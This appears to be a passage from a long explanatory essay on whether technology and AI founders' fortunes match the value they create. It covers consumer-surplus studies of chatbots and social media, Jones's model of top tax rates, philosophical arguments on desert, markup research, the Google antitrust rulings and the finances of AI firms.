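The effect on national living standards looks smaller. In *GDP-B* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues estimated that counting the gains from Facebook adds 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to the growth of American welfare, and that counting improvements in smartphones adds about 0.63 points.

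### What generative AI is worth to its users

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to AI chatbots in *What is Generative AI Worth?* They surveyed about 1,900 American users in March 2026 and offered each one a randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500 to give up all such tools for a month. The share who refused at each amount forms a demand curve, and the area under it gives an average value of $124.50 per user per month. With 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025.

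By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion, according to Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*. The value per user fell slightly between March and July, so the latest increase came from new users.

Users value chatbots very unevenly. Half of them would give up every chatbot for about $11 a month. If everyone valued the tools at that amount, the yearly total would be about $16 billion. Another 12% refused even $500. The calculation caps their value at $500 each, which contributes $60 to the average of $124.50, so nearly half of the measured benefit comes from about an eighth of the users. These users may value the tools at more than $500. But the offers were hypothetical, and someone who refuses a hypothetical $500 might well accept real money.

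An article by Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), estimates the consumer surplus from AI in 2024 at $97 billion and the main AI firms' American revenue at about $7 billion. In a presentation, Collis concluded that about 93% of the gains went to consumers ($97 billion of $104 billion).

That resembles Nordhaus's result, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as consistent with it, although they give his estimate as around 3%. The comparison is looser than it looks, partly because revenue isn't profit. AI firms must pay for chips, electricity and staff before their owners get anything (a later section looks at what is left). A single early year also can't show how the gains will be divided over the life of the technology, because firms often charge little at first to attract users, and investors in AI companies are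 paying for profits they expect much later.

The survey suggests one reason why users keep so much of the value for now. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no systematic difference between the values that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude place on AI, and people who used several tools didn't value them more highly than people who used one. The researchers think this may mean that the tools are easy to substitute for each other. A company can't charge much for a chatbot if its customers can switch to an equally good one, even if they would pay hundreds of dollars to avoid losing access to all chatbots.

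### Platforms that their own users would abolish

All these estimates assume that a person who demands money to leave a service must benefit from its existence. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested that assumption with more than 1,000 American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). They first asked how much money students would need to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked how much students would need if the other participants at their university had also been offered money to leave. Finally, they asked about shutting down the accounts of all participants at the university, including the student's own.

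| Situation, for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Leaving when others are also paid to leave | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Economists usually count the answers in the first row as consumer surplus, which puts Instagram's value to the average user at about $611 a year. The answers in the last row imply that Instagram makes the average user $78 a year worse off. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users placed a negative value on the platform's existence.

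These answers are consistent, because a student who leaves alone misses out on what everyone else is sharing. Compared with a campus without TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off when everybody uses it and $79 worse off after being the only one to quit, so a student deciding alone does better to stay. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, and students' most common reason for staying was the fear of missing out. People who never joined can lose as well. In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a summary of the work for policymakers, they report that 83% of students who didn't use TikTok would pay something to have it switched off on campus.

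The stakes were partly real, because the researchers told students that the mass shutdown would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at their university signed up. Participants put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less, so doubt about the shutdown probably didn't create the result. Bursztyn and colleagues also repeated the experiment with map apps, to check whether students disliked technology companies or had misunderstood the questions. The value of the apps stayed strongly positive when everyone would lose them together, and only 5% of respondents said they would prefer a world without them.

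College students aren't typical users, however, and four weeks is a short time. The evidence is also less tidy than the averages suggest. When the researchers simply asked users whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. TikTok looks worse than Instagram when students answer with money and better when they answer in words, so the exact percentages deserve less trust than the general finding. (Some press coverage, including Donaldson's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026), still quotes $59 and $28 for TikTok, from an older draft.)

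A much larger experiment measured people's moods instead of how much they valued the platforms. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink (2025) compared people who left a platform for the six weeks before the 2020 American election with others who left for only the first week. Staying off for the full six weeks improved people's scores on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. These effects are small, but the usual surplus figures would lead us to expect moods to worsen. The results also suggest that leaving while others stay may hurt less than people fear, in which case some users are giving up more time than it is worth to avoid being left out.

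Users of search engines, maps and probably AI tools seem to gain far more than the owners do, even if the exact amounts are doubtful. For social media, we can't tell from the usual figures whether users gain at all. Advertisers and people who earn a living on the platforms also benefit, and the students' answers don't include those gains. But many users would pay to abolish these platforms, and the owners earn advertising revenue from users who are trapped as well as from those who are glad to be there. It therefore makes no sense to estimate the benefit to everyone else by multiplying an owner's fortune by 45.

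## Are fortunes of this size needed or deserved?

Whether an innovation required a large reward and whether its founder deserved that reward are separate questions that depend on different evidence, though defenders of billionaires often treat them as one. Even if the public gains far more from an innovation than its owners do, the same innovation might have happened for a tenth of the money. Or the full reward might have been necessary, even though the founder who received it was mostly lucky.

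"Need" can also refer either to what billionaires can spend or to what motivates people to build. Prospect's *The billionaire problem* (2023) uses the first sense when it argues that no billionaire needs all their money, because most could give away 90% or even 99% of it and still live in luxury. This is true, but defenders of large fortunes mean that people build more when they can expect to get very rich. A Hoover Institution essay written after Zohran Mamdani's election claims that Jeff Bezos would have worked less hard and innovated less if nobody could be a billionaire. It offers no evidence for this, and his career doesn't show whether it is true. Bezos was a billionaire by 1999 and ran Amazon for two more decades, so he didn't stop once he had a billion dollars, but he still had many billions more to gain, which a cap would have ruled out.

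### Charles Jones's model

The economist Charles Jones develops the incentive argument in more detail in *Taxing Top Incomes in a World of Ideas* (2022). His argument builds on the fact that people can share an idea without using it up. A loaf of bread feeds one family, but every shop in the world can copy a better way of stocking shelves. If a high tax leads an innovator to work less, everyone who would have used the idea is poorer, whereas few other people lose much if a baker bakes less.

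A government could try to avoid this by subsidising research while taxing the rich heavily. Jones replies that subsidies mostly reach formal research. Walmart, for example, reported no research spending in 2018, although its methods changed retailing. The reward for that kind of innovation is a high income, so a tax on high incomes also discourages new ideas.

The model depends on the keep rate, which is the share of an extra dollar that a top earner has left after tax. In Jones's main example, a 1% rise in the keep rate makes entrepreneurs put in 0.2% more effort, and 1% more ideas raises the country's output by 0.5%. Multiplying the two gives 0.1, so:

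$$\frac{\text{new output}}{\text{old output}} = \left(\frac{\text{new keep rate}}{\text{old keep rate}}\right)^{0.1}$$

Cutting the top tax rate from 75% to 50% doubles the share of each extra dollar that top earners keep, from 25% to 50%. Output rises in the long run by a factor of 2^0.1, or about 7%. The top rate applies to about 10% of national income, so the government loses revenue equal to 2.5% of national income. If the bottom 90% bear all of that loss, it costs them about 2.8% of their income, and they still gain overall. They would break even if the exponent were 0.04 instead of 0.1.

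Jones also derives the top rate that raises the most revenue. Stantcheva (2019), in *Discussion of Chad Jones “Taxing Top Incomes in a World of Ideas”*, puts the formula into words, roughly as follows, where *E* is the percentage rise in output when the keep rate rises by 1%:

$$\text{top rate} = \frac{1 - \text{basic rate} \times \dfrac{\text{everyone else's income}}{\text{income taxed at the top rate}} \times E}{1 + \dfrac{\text{top earners' income}}{\text{income taxed at the top rate}} \times E}$$

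The numerator accounts for the tax lost from ordinary workers when fewer ideas lead to lower wages. The denominator accounts for the fall in top earners' own income. Jones sets the basic rate at 20% and assumes that top earners receive 15% of total income and that 10% of total income is taxed at the top rate. He sets *E* at 0.13, of which 0.1 comes from ideas and 0.03 from managers' effort. The result is (1 − 0.2 × 8.5 × 0.13)/(1 + 1.5 × 0.13), or 65%. Without the effect on ideas, it would be 91%.

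The tax rate that raises the most revenue is higher than the rate that is best for workers, because slower innovation reduces their wages as well as public revenue. The table gives both rates, depending on how much output rises when the stock of ideas grows by 1%.

| Rise in output from 1% more ideas | Top rate that raises most revenue | Top rate that is best for workers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 76% |
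| 0.125% | 84% | 57% |
| 0.25% | 77% | 40% |
| 0.5% | 65% | 9% |
| 1% | 45% | −43% (a subsidy) |

Jones considers all of the last four rows plausible, so the model supports anything from a fairly high tax to a large subsidy. If entrepreneurs' effort responds half as strongly, the 9% rate becomes 50%. He says he isn't trying to find the correct rate, only to show that economists who leave ideas out of their analysis could be far off, and the model does show this.

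This argument is less convincing as a defence of the largest fortunes. Stantcheva asks whether top incomes come mainly from innovation or from other things, such as rents. If they come mainly from rents, a low top tax rate mostly rewards people for something other than new ideas. The model also covers only earned income, while most of a technology founder's gain is in unsold shares, which income tax doesn't cover.

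In the simplest version of Jones's model, the tax rate has no effect on how hard extremely talented people work. A higher tax makes extra work pay less, but it also leaves a founder poorer and therefore keener to earn, and for these people the two effects cancel out. Jones adds a tax rebate that depends on talent to make them respond, because studies find that top earners do respond to tax. But most of the people in such studies have ordinary high incomes, not fortunes of $100 billion.

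The model also seems at odds with American history. The top tax rate was above 90% for much of the 1950s and early 1960s, when the economy grew unusually fast. Over the next two decades, both the top rate and growth fell. Jones suggests that heavy public investment in basic research may have made up for the high taxes, and that growth might have slowed even more without the later tax cuts. Neither explanation can be tested directly, but if he is right about public research, how a government spends the tax may matter as much as the rate.

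### What inventors do when taxes change

Evidence on inventors points in two directions. Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?*, linked the patents of 1.2 million American inventors to their tax returns. The highest-paid 1% of inventors received 22% of all inventors' income, and those with the most-cited patents earned over $1 million a year in their forties. Bell and colleagues then built a model of who chooses to become an inventor. In the version where people know their own ability, it comes down to two proportions:

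$$\text{inventors} \propto (1-\text{tax rate})^{1.26} \qquad \text{innovation} \propto (1-\text{tax rate})^{0.26}$$

The measure of innovation weights each inventor by the quality of their work. A 40% tax cuts the number of inventors by 48%, since 0.6^1.26 is about 0.52, but it cuts innovation by only about 12.5%. The tax deters people who would have made minor inventions, but a star inventor who could earn millions would still choose to invent.

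Bell and colleagues think that governments could do far more by introducing children to innovation. They estimate that moving a child from an area with few inventors (the 25th percentile) to one with many (the 75th) raises the child's chance of becoming an inventor by 37%. If women, minorities and children from poor families invented as often as white men from rich families, the United States would have four times as many inventors. These estimates rest on data about where children grew up, while the prediction about taxes comes only from the model and leaves out how hard inventors work and where they live.

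Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues (2021), in *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century*, measured how inventors responded to taxes, using American patents since 1920. A state that raises taxes may be changing in other ways, so they compared inventors in the same state and year who were in different tax brackets. They also used changes in federal tax, which don't depend on conditions in any one state. When inventors kept 10% more of each extra dollar, they produced about 8% more patents, with little change in average quality. More inventors also moved to states with lower taxes, but these moves shift innovation between states and add little to the country's total.

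In the model of Bell and colleagues, star inventors hardly respond to tax, but Jones reports from the appendix to Akcigit and colleagues that the most prolific tenth of inventors respond strongly to the tax rate on high incomes, and other inventors only weakly. Both could be right, because a star may become an inventor whatever the tax rate and still produce less when taxes are high. Akcigit and colleagues can't observe people who never patent anything, so they have no evidence on career choice.

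Neither study offers much evidence on whether a founder needs $300 billion. Even inventors at the 99th percentile in Bell and colleagues' data earned $1.6 million a year. How much a larger prize motivates founders depends heavily on their attitude to risk. Jones cites a study by Robert Hall and Susan Woodward in which nearly 75% of founders backed by venture capital got nothing when they left their companies, while a few got more than a billion dollars. Suppose a founder has a 1% chance of making $1 billion and will otherwise have $1 million. If the founder is as cautious as economists often assume (with satisfaction equal to minus one divided by wealth), this gamble is worth as much to them as a guaranteed $1,010,091. Raising the prize to $100 billion would increase that amount by only ten dollars, to $1,010,101.

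A founder who cares only about the average outcome would value the same change at $990 million. People who start rocket companies are probably less cautious than most, but few of them would probably give up because the prize was $10 billion instead of $100 billion. A better argument for large fortunes is that founders invest them, as Elon Musk did with his first $200 million. This argument supports letting founders keep hundreds of millions, and perhaps billions, to back ideas that banks and funds reject. It is weaker for much larger sums, because a founder with a good record can raise money from others.

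### If a rival would have launched a year later

As the example of Bezos and Amazon showed, a founder deserves credit only for bringing a product sooner than a rival would have. If the rival was a year behind, even a small share of the benefits can be more than the founder added. Suppose a product brings total benefits of $10 billion a year forever. At a discount rate of 8%, those benefits are worth $125 billion today, and getting them a year earlier is worth $9.3 billion. Suppose also that the winner's network keeps rivals out for good, so the owners earn extra profit of $1 billion a year. That is only a tenth of the benefits, but it is worth $12.5 billion today, which is more than the $9.3 billion they contributed.

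On the same assumptions, owners who keep Nordhaus's 2.2% of the benefits would receive more than they added only if a rival was less than about four months behind. A low average share is therefore a good defence for most innovators, but not for those who only narrowly beat a rival.

In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), the law professor Mark Lemley argues that two or more independent teams come up with almost every important invention at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for the telephone on the same day, and one historian counts eight inventors of the steamboat. An older study that Lemley cites documented 148 cases of simultaneous invention. John Howells and Ron Katznelson dispute his account, and he rejects their critique in *Lemley Responds* (2011). Even if Lemley is right about inventions, companies may be different. He notes that most first inventors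 are bad at turning their invention into a product, so the person who does it well may be harder to replace than the inventor.

If ten teams race for a prize and any of them would have succeeded within a year, no single winner is essential, but a smaller prize might slow down all ten. Lemley suggests that patents may motivate inventors this way, by making them afraid of losing. Close rivals therefore weaken the winner's claim to deserve the whole fortune, but they don't show that society could have paid much less.

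### Entitlement and desert

The philosopher Robert Nozick defended large fortunes without claiming that anybody deserves them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he lets readers start from any distribution of wealth they consider fair. A million fans then each pay an extra 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play basketball, and Chamberlain ends up with $250,000. Nozick argues that the result is also fair because everyone paid willingly. To preserve the original distribution, he says, a government would have to keep stopping people from spending their own money as they like.

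Nozick calls Chamberlain's claim an entitlement. A person is entitled to what they acquired fairly or received from someone who was entitled to it, whether or not they earned it by talent or effort. A lottery winner or an heir can therefore be entitled to their wealth. A founder isn't entitled to wealth from fraud or an illegal monopoly.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that the fans agreed to hand over 25 cents, but their neighbours and children never agreed to live alongside someone with so much power over them. This objection seems far-fetched at $250,000, but it is much stronger against a fortune large enough to buy a newspaper or fund an election campaign.

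The economist Gregory Mankiw goes further than Nozick by arguing that people can deserve high incomes. In *Spreading the Wealth Around*, Mankiw (2010) proposes a "Just Deserts Theory", under which people's pay should reflect their contribution to society. His 2013 essay adapts the Chamberlain example, as OFCE points out. Everyone in an imaginary society earns the same until an entrepreneur like Steve Jobs sells each of them a new product for $100. Every buyer is better off, so Mankiw doubts that the government should undo the resulting inequality. He agrees that wealth from political favours is different, but he doesn't think such wealth explains the rise in top incomes.

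Mankiw also attacks the idea that redistribution is a kind of insurance that people would choose if they didn't know whether they would be rich or poor. PBS's *Defending the One Percent* recounts his argument that people in that position would also agree to compulsory kidney donation, in case they turned out to have kidney disease. Few of us accept compulsory donation, because we think people have a right to their own organs, and Mankiw thinks they have a similar right to the fruits of their labour.

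*Defending the One Percent?* (2014), a reply in a philosophy journal, separates three claims in Mankiw's argument: that high earners contribute a lot, that their contributions cause their high incomes, and that the contributions justify those incomes. The third claim doesn't follow from the first two. A nurse and a film star may both be paid for what they contribute, but that doesn't show why a fair reward should depend on market value rather than effort or need.

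Contributions are also hard to divide. If a founder and an engineer can make $10 million together and nothing apart, each adds $10 million, and they can't both be paid that much. Jones's model has the same problem for a whole economy. Workers and managers together add exactly as much as the economy produces, and in his main example applied ideas add another 50%, so paying everyone what they add would take 150% of output. Some other rule has to determine who gets less than they add. *Just Deserts?*, an essay that rejects Mankiw's theory of pay, puts much more weight on bargaining power.

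The Week's *Why the conservative defense of inequality makes no sense* argues that most of what we produce depends on inherited knowledge, such as algebra and electricity, so if people received strictly what they deserved, much of today's income would go to the dead. Public research strengthens this argument. The American military paid for the network that became the internet, and the National Science Foundation supported the project in which Larry Page and Sergey Brin, then students, developed Google's search methods. Defenders can answer that everyone inherited the same knowledge, but only Page and Brin built Google. That is a good reason to give them some credit, but it doesn't establish how much of Google's value is due to them.

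Luck weakens the claim further. Bell and colleagues also found that children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half, according to an abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution (2017). Test scores in early childhood explained little of the gap. Nozick answered such arguments by saying that people can be entitled to what they make with talents and advantages they did nothing to deserve. For example, a painter is entitled to her painting even if she did nothing to deserve her eyesight. This works as a defense of entitlement, but it helps Mankiw less, because his argument requires the size of the reward to match something the person did.

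In *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel reject the assumption, shared by Nozick and Mankiw, that people own their pre-tax income and the government then takes some of it. They argue that nobody would have a billion dollars in shares without courts, company law, patents and the taxes that pay for them, and that people's property is whatever a fair set of rules, including tax rules, leaves them with. On this view, a founder can't object to a tax just by saying that the money was already theirs.

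This is a strong reply to the kidney analogy, because people would have kidneys even without company law. But Murphy and Nagel don't show that heavy taxes are fair. If people choose the rules of property, they still need reasons to choose one set over another, and those reasons may include incentives, freedom and the expectations people formed under the old rules.

### A limit on wealth

The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns thinks fair rules would limit how much wealth a person can have. She calls this view limitarianism, and in a 2024 book of that name she suggests a limit of roughly 10 million dollars, pounds or euros per person in a country with good public services. One of her reasons is that very rich people can turn money into influence that other citizens can't match, which undermines political equality (a later section examines the evidence). Another is that money above the limit adds almost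 nothing to its owner's life but could pay for unmet needs such as food, medicine or action on climate change.

The Hoover essay objects to any such line on the ground that, if a person may have $100 million, there is no clear reason why making another $10,000 is bad. The same objection applies to many sensible rules, such as speed limits, since driving doesn't become dangerous at exactly one mile an hour over the limit. A harder problem is what the limit would achieve. The billionaires on Forbes' March 2026 list had about $20 trillion beyond the first $10 million each, or some $2,400 for every person in the world. Governments could collect this wealth only once, and they would get less than $20 trillion, because forced sales would push share prices down and a worldwide limit would leave no rich buyers.

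In *Wealth Without Limits* (2022), a reply to Robeyns, Jessica Flanigan and Christopher Freiman argue that billionaires mostly invest their wealth, and that those investments and the products they finance may help people in need more than government spending would. They also doubt that a limit is the right way to reduce political inequality, since fame and connections bring influence too. Their point about needs is the stronger one, and Jones's model shows how it could be true. At his central parameter values, a 65% top tax rate raises the most money for people in need, but a 9% rate leaves workers better off. The model can't be used to assess a limit, though, because taken literally it predicts, implausibly, that a 100% top rate would reduce the country's output to zero.

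The reply on politics is less persuasive. A film star also has influence, but can't buy a social network. Robeyns's political argument would apply even if every billionaire had created a hundred times what they own, so someone can fully accept the value argument and still want a limit. Someone can also oppose a limit or a high tax without believing that the rich created what they own. Nozick would let an heir who has created nothing keep everything, and Jones's reasoning could favour a low tax on a founder who was merely lucky, because a government has to set the tax rate before anyone knows which founders will succeed.

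## Do platform and AI companies profit from market power?

The failure argument starts from the premise that competition gradually removes extra profit. In web search, rivals have not reduced Google's share, which rose from about 80% of American searches in 2009 to nearly 90% in 2020. A federal court ruled in 2024 that Google had protected this position illegally. The size of such a share doesn't show whether a firm won it by offering the best product, by keeping rivals away from customers, or by doing first one and then the other.

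### How one firm comes to serve a whole market

A program may cost $1 billion to write but almost nothing to supply to one more user. A firm with 200 million users can recover that cost by charging each of them $5. If two firms write their own versions and split the users equally, each must charge $10. A single firm can therefore be the cheapest way to serve everyone, but users benefit only if something stops it from charging far more than $5. A price above the cost of supplying one more user does not prove market power, because a software firm that charged only that cost would go bankrupt.

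The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) why someone slightly better than the competition can win most of the sales and earn far more than the next best. Listeners don't treat several mediocre singers as a substitute for one excellent one, and recordings let the excellent singer reach a mass audience.

Software fits this description even better than music. Suppose users value one map app at $10 a month and its rival at $9, and neither costs anything to run. The rival can cut its price to zero, so the better app can charge about $1. At that price it wins all 200 million users and earns $2.4 billion a year, while the rival earns nothing. This example strongly supports defenders of large fortunes, because the better app's profit equals the extra value it offers and disappears once the rival catches up.

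Network effects can let an established company charge more. Suppose a social network is worth $10 a month to each user when everyone is on it, while an empty rival is worth $2 to someone who moves there alone. The established network can charge up to $8, or take the equivalent in advertising, even if the rival would be worth $11 once everybody had moved. Most of that $8 comes from the users' value to each other. Network effects therefore create value for users but also block rivals. Regulators can sometimes preserve that value while making it easier for rivals to compete. For example, phone companies must connect calls to each other's customers, so a newcomer's customers can call everyone from its first day.

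Data has a similar double effect. Clicks show which results people wanted, so a search engine improves as more people use it, and a small rival can't easily learn the same things. The benefit shrinks as data accumulates, since another million searches for the weather improve the results very little, but a search engine still needs an enormous number of users to answer rare queries well.

Switching costs, by contrast, create hardly any value. These are the time, money and trouble of changing supplier, such as rewriting a company's software or moving a family's photographs. If changing supplier costs a customer the equivalent of $3 a month, the current supplier can charge $3 a month more than an equally good rival. Earlier discounts may offset some of this extra charge, because firms offer them to attract customers they expect to lock in.

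### Are markups rising?

If these mechanisms have become more important, prices should have risen relative to costs across the economy. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimated that American firms charged on average 21% more than marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) in 1980 and 61% more in 2016.

Companies don't publish their marginal costs, so the economists inferred them from accounts. They relied on a result that holds for any firm that keeps its costs as low as it can:

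$$\frac{\text{price}}{\text{marginal cost}} = \theta \times \frac{\text{sales}}{\text{spending on variable inputs}}$$

Variable inputs are things a firm can quickly buy more of, such as materials and working hours, and θ is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more of them. Suppose a firm spends $70 on variable inputs and sells 100 units at $1 each, with θ at 0.85. Using 1% more inputs costs 70 cents and yields 0.85 more units, so one more unit costs about 82 cents. The price is 21% above that cost, which is the firm's markup. If the firm later needs only $53 of inputs for the same sales, the markup rises to 60%.

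De Loecker and colleagues found that the median markup hardly changed, while the highest markups rose sharply and firms with high markups gained market share. One would expect this pattern if a few firms in each industry were becoming superstars.

Critics dispute how much markups have risen. One objection is that the measure of variable inputs leaves out much of what firms spend on marketing, management and research. If a company replaces factory workers with programmers, its measured markup may rise sharply without the company becoming more profitable. De Loecker and colleagues answered that overhead had grown, but by less than markups, and that the average profit rate had also risen, from 1% to 8% of sales.

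The method of averaging also affects the estimate. De Loecker and Eeckhout's 2017 draft put the average markup at 67%, but according to Overcoming Bias, a blog by the economist Robin Hanson, dividing the firms' total sales by their total variable costs gave a markup of only 26%. For example, if one firm spends $100 and sells for $110, and another spends $20 and sells for $60, together they sell for 42% more than they spend. But the sales-weighted average of their separate markups is 77%, because the firm with the higher markup accounts for a larger share of sales than of costs. The markup on total costs is the better guide to how much money passes from buyers to owners.

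The data also cover only companies listed on the stock market, as Equitable Growth's *Markups, macroeconomics, and the changing U.S. economy* notes. And the formula doesn't distinguish high prices from low wages, since underpaying staff reduces spending on inputs just as efficiency does. Part of what looks like power over customers could therefore be power over workers, which was Oxfam's original complaint.

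The estimates are still disputed. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2025) challenged them in a formal comment, De Loecker and his co-authors replied, and the critics answered the reply. The 61% figure is therefore a poor basis for any precise claim about how much monopoly costs the public.

David Autor and colleagues offered a more favourable explanation in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020). They argued that globalisation and new technology help the most productive firms win more of each market. These firms spend a smaller share of their income on labour, so their growth lowers the overall labour share (the part of income that goes to workers) even if no firm's own share changes. If one firm pays workers 70% of the value it adds and an equally large one pays 50%, their combined labour share is 60%. If the second firm grows to 80% of the market, the combined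 share falls to 54%. Autor and colleagues found that most of the decline came from this shift between firms, and that sales became more concentrated mainly in industries with faster technical progress.

Both teams see business moving towards firms with high margins. *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, a later review by De Loecker and Eeckhout, also attributes much of the rise in markups to shifting market shares. The two teams disagree about why these firms are gaining business. Economy-wide averages can't settle that, so particular cases are more informative.

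### Growth or a larger slice

Share prices can also help show how much owners have gained from a change in how income is divided. *How the Wealth Was Won* (Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson, 2025) studies why the value of American corporate shares, per person and after inflation, rose by 7.2% a year from 1989 to 2017. In its model, share prices depend on output, the part of output that goes to shareholders, interest rates, and the extra return investors demand for risk. The model divides the rise as follows.

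| Cause | Share of the rise |
|---|---|
| Income shifted to shareholders, mostly from workers | 40% |
| Economic growth | 25% |
| Investors demanded less compensation for risk | 21% |
| Lower interest rates | 14% |

A small shift in income can have such a large effect because shareholders receive what is left after everyone else is paid. If companies produce $100 and shareholders get $20, moving $5 from wages to profits cuts everyone else's combined income by about 6% but raises shareholders' income by 25%.

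Wealth that grows 7.2% a year increases about sevenfold in 28 years. If the yearly rate were 40% lower, or 4.3%, it would slightly more than triple. From 1952 to 1988, share values grew only a third as much, and economic growth accounted for more than 100% of the increase.

This is among the best evidence for the critics' broader claim, because it suggests that owners gained more from taking a larger share of income than from economic growth. The exact split is less certain, since an earlier version by the same three economists attributed 54% of the increase to the shift in income. Market power could have caused that shift, but so could automation, weaker unions or production moving abroad, and the breakdown doesn't distinguish among them. The data also stop in 2017 and cover shareholders as a whole, not technology founders specifically.

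### What the court found about Google

The Google search case comes closer to testing market power directly, because lawyers could demand internal documents and question executives under oath. American law allows a firm to win a monopoly with a better product, but not to protect it by shutting out rivals. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general web search and in the text ads shown with search results.

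Mehta accepted that Google's engineers had built the best search engine in the industry. But Google broke the law through contracts that made its search engine the default on phones and in browsers. It paid Apple and other partners $26.3 billion for this placement in 2021. The contracts covered about half of all American searches, which left rivals with fewer searches to learn from. By Mehta's account, Google collected as much user data in 13 months as Microsoft's Bing did in over 17 years.

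The ruling also cited signs that Google didn't fear losing customers. An internal 2020 study concluded that Google could make its search results significantly worse without losing search revenue. Mehta also found that Google had raised the price of text ads without having to worry about competitors.

Google paid the $26.3 billion to the firms that controlled the phones and browsers, so that part of its monopoly profit went to them rather than to Google's owners or users. Apple, itself a powerful company, could demand so much because it could have sent its customers to another search engine.

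In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues tested why American computer users stay with Google. When the researchers required Google users to choose a search engine, Bing's market share rose by 1.1 percentage points. But when they paid people to use Bing for two weeks, a third of those who accepted wanted to keep it. Many users evidently stay with Google because they believe it is better, and some change their minds after trying Bing.

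In the researchers' model, correcting such beliefs and removing the obstacles to choice would raise Bing's share by 15 percentage points, leaving Google still far ahead, and make each user about $6 a year better off. The $6 doesn't measure the full harm, because it excludes what advertisers might save and any improvements that stronger competition might bring over time. Still, the results suggest that quality, or a reputation for it, explains more of Google's lead than the contracts do.

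The remedies left most of Google's position in place. In September 2025 Mehta barred exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. He refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, and he let it keep paying to be the default search engine. One of his reasons was that AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. The government wants an appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision to let Google share advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the whole verdict overturned. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's argument that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws".

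A separate case over the software that places advertisements on websites ended similarly. The court found an illegal monopoly, but in September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema declined to order the sale of Google's advertising businesses. The Department of Justice (2026) called the outcome "substantial relief" because Google must make its products work closely with those of its rivals. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, objects that both judges found violations and then left Google with the means to repeat them. (He works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government.)

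The search case supports the policy part of the failure argument. The government sued in October 2020, and six years later Google can still pay to be the default search engine. But the case doesn't show how much of Larry Page's and Sergey Brin's wealth comes from monopoly profit, because the court never had to compare Google's profits with those of a company that had won the same users without default contracts.

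### Who makes money from AI?

In AI, profits are high at the start of the supply chain and scarce at the end. Nvidia designs the chips that do most of the computing. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon install these chips in data centres and rent out the computing power. Laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic use that power to train models, then sell access to the models.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Operating margin |
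|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67% |
| Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $0.97 billion | 8% |
| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.57 billion | −3% |
| OpenAI | All of 2025 | $13.1 billion | −$20.9 billion | −160% |

Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter, which was 56% of its revenue and about five times OpenAI's revenue for all of 2025. Data centres brought in about 93% of Nvidia's revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

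Nvidia's gross margin of 74.8% means it sold its products for almost four times what they cost to produce. If it had halved every price and sold the same quantity, its customers would have saved $58 billion in the quarter. After paying for production, research and administration, Nvidia would still have made an operating profit of nearly $20 billion, about a third of its reduced revenue. Few industries earn such margins for long. Some of the extra profit rewards decades of engineering, and some arises because demand for AI chips has grown faster than supply.

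OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, or $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, and close to half of that spending went to Microsoft, according to leaked accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Microsoft earns revenue from this spending but also bears part of OpenAI's loss, as one of its largest shareholders.

Anthropic's finances look healthier but change quickly. At the end of 2025 it collected less than 70 cents of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing, and by the second quarter of 2026 it collected more than two dollars, as Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, explains. Then it needed more capacity at short notice. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the return to losses to that purchase. (Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was a startling $104 billion, but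 $94 billion of it was an accounting charge related to financing, not money spent.)

Anthropic has committed to spend far more than its current revenue can cover. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts its computing and infrastructure commitments at $895.4 billion, with $70 billion due within 12 months. At the third-quarter rate, its revenue is $68 billion a year. Tully calculates that about 70% of the $630 billion in Anthropic's seven main contracts is non-cancellable. Those contracts protect its suppliers against a fall in demand, at least while Anthropic can pay.

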